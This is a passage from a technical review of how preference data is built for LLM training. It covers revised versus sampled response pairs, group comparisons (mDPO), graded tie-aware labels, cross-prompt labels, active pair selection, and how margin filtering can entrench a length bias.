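| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's original | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two samples from Llama, judged | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two UltraFeedback responses, judged | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over Llama's | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows use the same two models, and GPT-4-turbo supplies the chosen response in both. Having GPT-4-turbo revise Llama's answer worked far better than having it write a new one. Llama improved by 2.45 points when it imitated GPT-4-turbo's own answers, so those answers weren't bad in themselves. The harm came from contrasting them with Llama's, probably because the two sets of answers differed in many ways unrelated to quality.

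The evidence that revision works better than judging two samples is weaker. Revision did worse with DPO and better only with the new loss, and its lead with that loss shrank from 3 points to 0.6 on a later version of the test. Taking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates the scores. The gain was 7.65 by that method, but 2.93 when averaged over all checkpoints.

The revisions weren't very minimal either, differing from the originals by only 12% fewer characters than two independent Llama samples differed from each other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for clearer, more correct and more engaging revisions, and the trained model's answers grew by about 520 characters. Revision reduces accidental differences between the responses and removes the need for a judge, but it requires a stronger model to revise a response for every pair. The policy also learns that model's habits, and no one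 checks that each revision is an improvement.

### Comparing groups of responses

Some properties, such as diversity, belong to a model's distribution of responses, so a labeler who sees one response from each of two models can't judge them. If a user asks for a random digit, 7 is as good an answer as 3, but a model that nearly always outputs 7 is doing the task badly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, therefore compare groups. Their version of DPO, called mDPO, averages the log-ratios in each group before taking the difference:

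L_mDPO = −log sigmoid(β × mean_w log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β × mean_l log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

Here mean_w is the average over the k responses in the chosen group and mean_l is the average over those in the rejected group. Suppose the chosen group is 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and the rejected group is 7, 7, 7, 7, 3. Since 7 makes up a fifth of the chosen group and four fifths of the rejected one, training pushes it down with a weight of 0.6. It also pushes 3 down with a weight of 0.2 and raises 1, 2, 4 and 9 by 0.2 each. If we drew only one response at random from each group, both would sometimes be 7, and 4% of the time the chosen response would be 7 and the rejected one 3.

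At the first training step, single responses drawn at random give the same average update as whole groups. At that step, grouping changes only the variance, which falls to 1/k of its single-response value if the k responses in a group are independent. Single pairs can therefore also teach diversity, provided the chosen responses come from a more diverse source.

In a test on random numbers, ordinary DPO gave more even results than plain imitation on 99% of prompts, and mDPO gave more even results than DPO on 80%. In a test on pictures of people in various occupations, the chance that two images of the same occupation would show different genders rose from 0.11 to 0.32 with imitation of a balanced set, 0.28 with DPO and 0.35 with mDPO. Most of the improvement came from the balanced data rather than the new loss.

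Grouping also helps when a fixed rule supplies noisy labels. Suppose a stronger model's response is better in 70% of pairs. If quality follows a bell curve, the average of five responses from the stronger model will beat the average of five from the weaker one 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues paired Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B and always labeled the larger model's responses as preferred. Groups of two or three worked better than single responses. When GPT-4o labeled the pairs or groups instead, the results were better than with the rule, and grouping had no clear advantage.

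Grouping reduces response-sampling noise but requires generating and processing k times as many responses in training. It also loses information, because one group label doesn't show which response in a good group is bad. In the random-number test, the researchers had to add a term for imitating the chosen responses, because without it the model tended to produce numbers outside the requested range.

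### Asking for more than a winner

A binary label on a near-tie forces the reward model to push two scores apart in a direction close to random. If the labeler can declare a tie, the same pair teaches that the scores should be close. Let Δ be the difference between the two scores and c a positive threshold. The ordered logit model, a standard tool for graded survey answers, gives

P(tie) = sigmoid(c − Δ) − sigmoid(−c − Δ)

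With c = 0.5, the probability of a tie is 24% when the scores are equal and 11% when they differ by 2. Further thresholds separate "slightly better" from "better", and so on.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train a reward model this way and learn the thresholds from the data. Earlier methods set such numbers by hand. Meta tried requiring a reward margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", for example. Another method turns each grade into a soft target, such as a 95% chance that A is better for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest. With a soft target q, the loss is

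−q log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−Δ)

For a label of q, the loss is lowest when the score gap Δ equals log[q / (1 − q)], which is 2.94 for 95% and 0.62 for 65%. An ordinary label corresponds to q = 1, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Repeated labels can supply q directly. If two of three people prefer A, q is two thirds and the best score difference is 0.69. A majority vote would reduce these labels to an ordinary label for A and discard the disagreement. However, labeling one pair three times costs as much as labeling three different pairs once each, and new pairs usually train a reward model on more kinds of response. Repetition is most useful for finding out whether a pair is a near-tie or whether a group of annotators is reliable.

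Afsharrad and colleagues tested three language models on two datasets with seven grades of preference, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Across two benchmarks, their main method had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons, so its advantage in accuracy is modest. It was better at recovering the grades themselves, coming within one grade on 72.5% of held-out test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best earlier method with thresholds added afterward.

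They also report that when their reward model ranked a pair wrongly, the average margin was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Confident errors are dangerous in reinforcement learning, so the smaller margin could be valuable. But the method penalizes large thresholds, which may shrink all the scores, so part of the difference could be only a change of scale.

Graded answers reduce labeling noise with little extra work, since the annotator is already reading both responses. Shifting every label by one grade hardly affected the results. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The method also performed as well with a quarter of the labels replaced by random grades as it did with clean labels. The main weakness is that everyone shares one set of thresholds, although one person's "better" may be another's "slightly better".

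### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses across prompts can give cleaner labels. Some prompts get better answers than others, so responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt.

In one worked example, response quality follows a bell curve, and labelers are more accurate when two responses differ more in quality. If the quality of responses to a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, labelers pick the better of two about 67% of the time. If differences between prompts raise the overall standard deviation to 2, labelers pick the better response about 78% of the time when the two come from different prompts.

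To test this, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated comparisons and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results overall than same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were made deliberately similar by pairing the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Reward models trained on those pairs often failed to improve on the base model. When the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt comparisons had little advantage but did no obvious harm.

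The paper reports that two random samples differed about as little as the two middle-ranked ones, and concludes that ordinary same-model pairs have the same problem. This is surprising because, for a bell curve, the average gap between two random samples is more than four times the gap between the two middle-ranked ones.

The larger doubt is whether people could do this labeling. A reward model did it, and it can score a poem and a refund policy on one scale, but a person may have no idea which is the better answer to its own prompt. Cross-prompt labels can also be easy to assign but unhelpful, if they mostly show which prompts are easy to answer well. Ordinary DPO can't use these labels, because its prompt-dependent term no longer cancels when the prompts differ.

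### Choosing comparisons by expected information

When human labels are the main expense, a developer can generate many pairs and pay only for the most useful. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose them using Fisher information. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information from one label about those weights is

(Φ_1 − Φ_2)(Φ_1 − Φ_2)ᵀ × p(1 − p)

Here Φ_1 and Φ_2 are lists of numbers describing the two responses, and p is the predicted chance that the first one wins. The first factor is close to zero if the responses are nearly identical. The second factor is largest when p is 1/2, as in the earlier calculation for a single pair.

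With a single feature of weight 1, a pair that differs by 0.1 on that feature gives 0.0025 units of information, a difference of 1 gives 0.20, and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. Information peaks at 0.44, when the difference is 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. With several features, the most informative pair can be two very different responses that are equally likely to win, such as an accurate but rude answer and a polite but vague one. The label for that pair shows how much accuracy matters relative to politeness. Two near-copies are also about equally likely to win, but their label shows almost nothing, and sampling twice from one model can produce many such pairs.

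Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, and rules based on this kind of information were the most effective and stable. Their method has to estimate p with the current reward model, so the model's early mistakes affect which pairs are selected. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators settle close calls by length, a rule that favors close calls will collect more of the labels most affected by that bias.

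A related rule picks the pair whose label is expected to reveal the most about the reward model's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies this rule to comparisons of action sequences. Suppose two reward models fit the data so far. If both predict an even split on a pair, the label can't help choose between the models. If one gives option A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the label is expected to give about half a bit of information about which model is right. The rule can therefore separate pairs that are truly close from pairs that the reward model hasn't yet learned to predict.

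*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) changes how the policy samples responses instead of choosing among existing pairs. In the theoretical version, at least half of the pairs combine a response from a version of the policy shifted toward the reference model with one from a version shifted further away from it. The remaining pairs are two ordinary samples from the policy. For example, if the policy hedges 70% of the time and the reference model 60%, then with β = 1 the version shifted toward the reference hedges 60% of the time and the other 78%. At β = 0.1, the shift on a single choice is less than one percentage point, but small shifts can add up over a long response.

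The sigmoid in the preference loss flattens large differences in reward, so wide gaps have too little influence on training. The sampling rule corrects for this by making wide gaps more common. Relative to ordinary sampling, it weights a pair 2.8 times as heavily when the policy's implied rewards predict a 90–10 split as when they predict an even one. This is almost the opposite of seeking out ties, because the aim is to improve the policy rather than to measure the reward evenly.

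Feng and colleagues used a simplified version to train Llama-3.1-8B in repeated rounds of DPO, and it reduced the labeling and computing needed by more than 40%. The same reward model provided the labels and measured success, so the reduction may be smaller with human annotators. The method makes better use of each label but doesn't make labels more accurate, and it needs probabilities from both models during generation.

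### What a margin filter can throw away

Many of these methods avoid hard pairs, and the simplest way is to delete every pair with a small reward margin. Xiao and colleagues found that policies trained only on pairs of nearly equal responses performed badly, but this does not show that removing such pairs from a broader dataset helps. In a test closer to filtering, Shen, Sharma and Qin removed pairs with similar responses and found a benefit mainly for their smallest reward model.

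Filtering removes the evidence that some differences are small, and it can remove most of the pairs on which people's tastes differ. It can also strengthen a bias. Suppose a reward model gives one point to the better response and one point to the longer response, and quality is unrelated to length. The margin between the two scores is 2 in the half of the pairs where the better response is longer, and 0 in the half where it is shorter. A developer who deletes every pair with a margin below 1 keeps only the first half. Every remaining label is correct, but the chosen response is always the longer one, so no remaining pair can teach the policy to tell quality from length.
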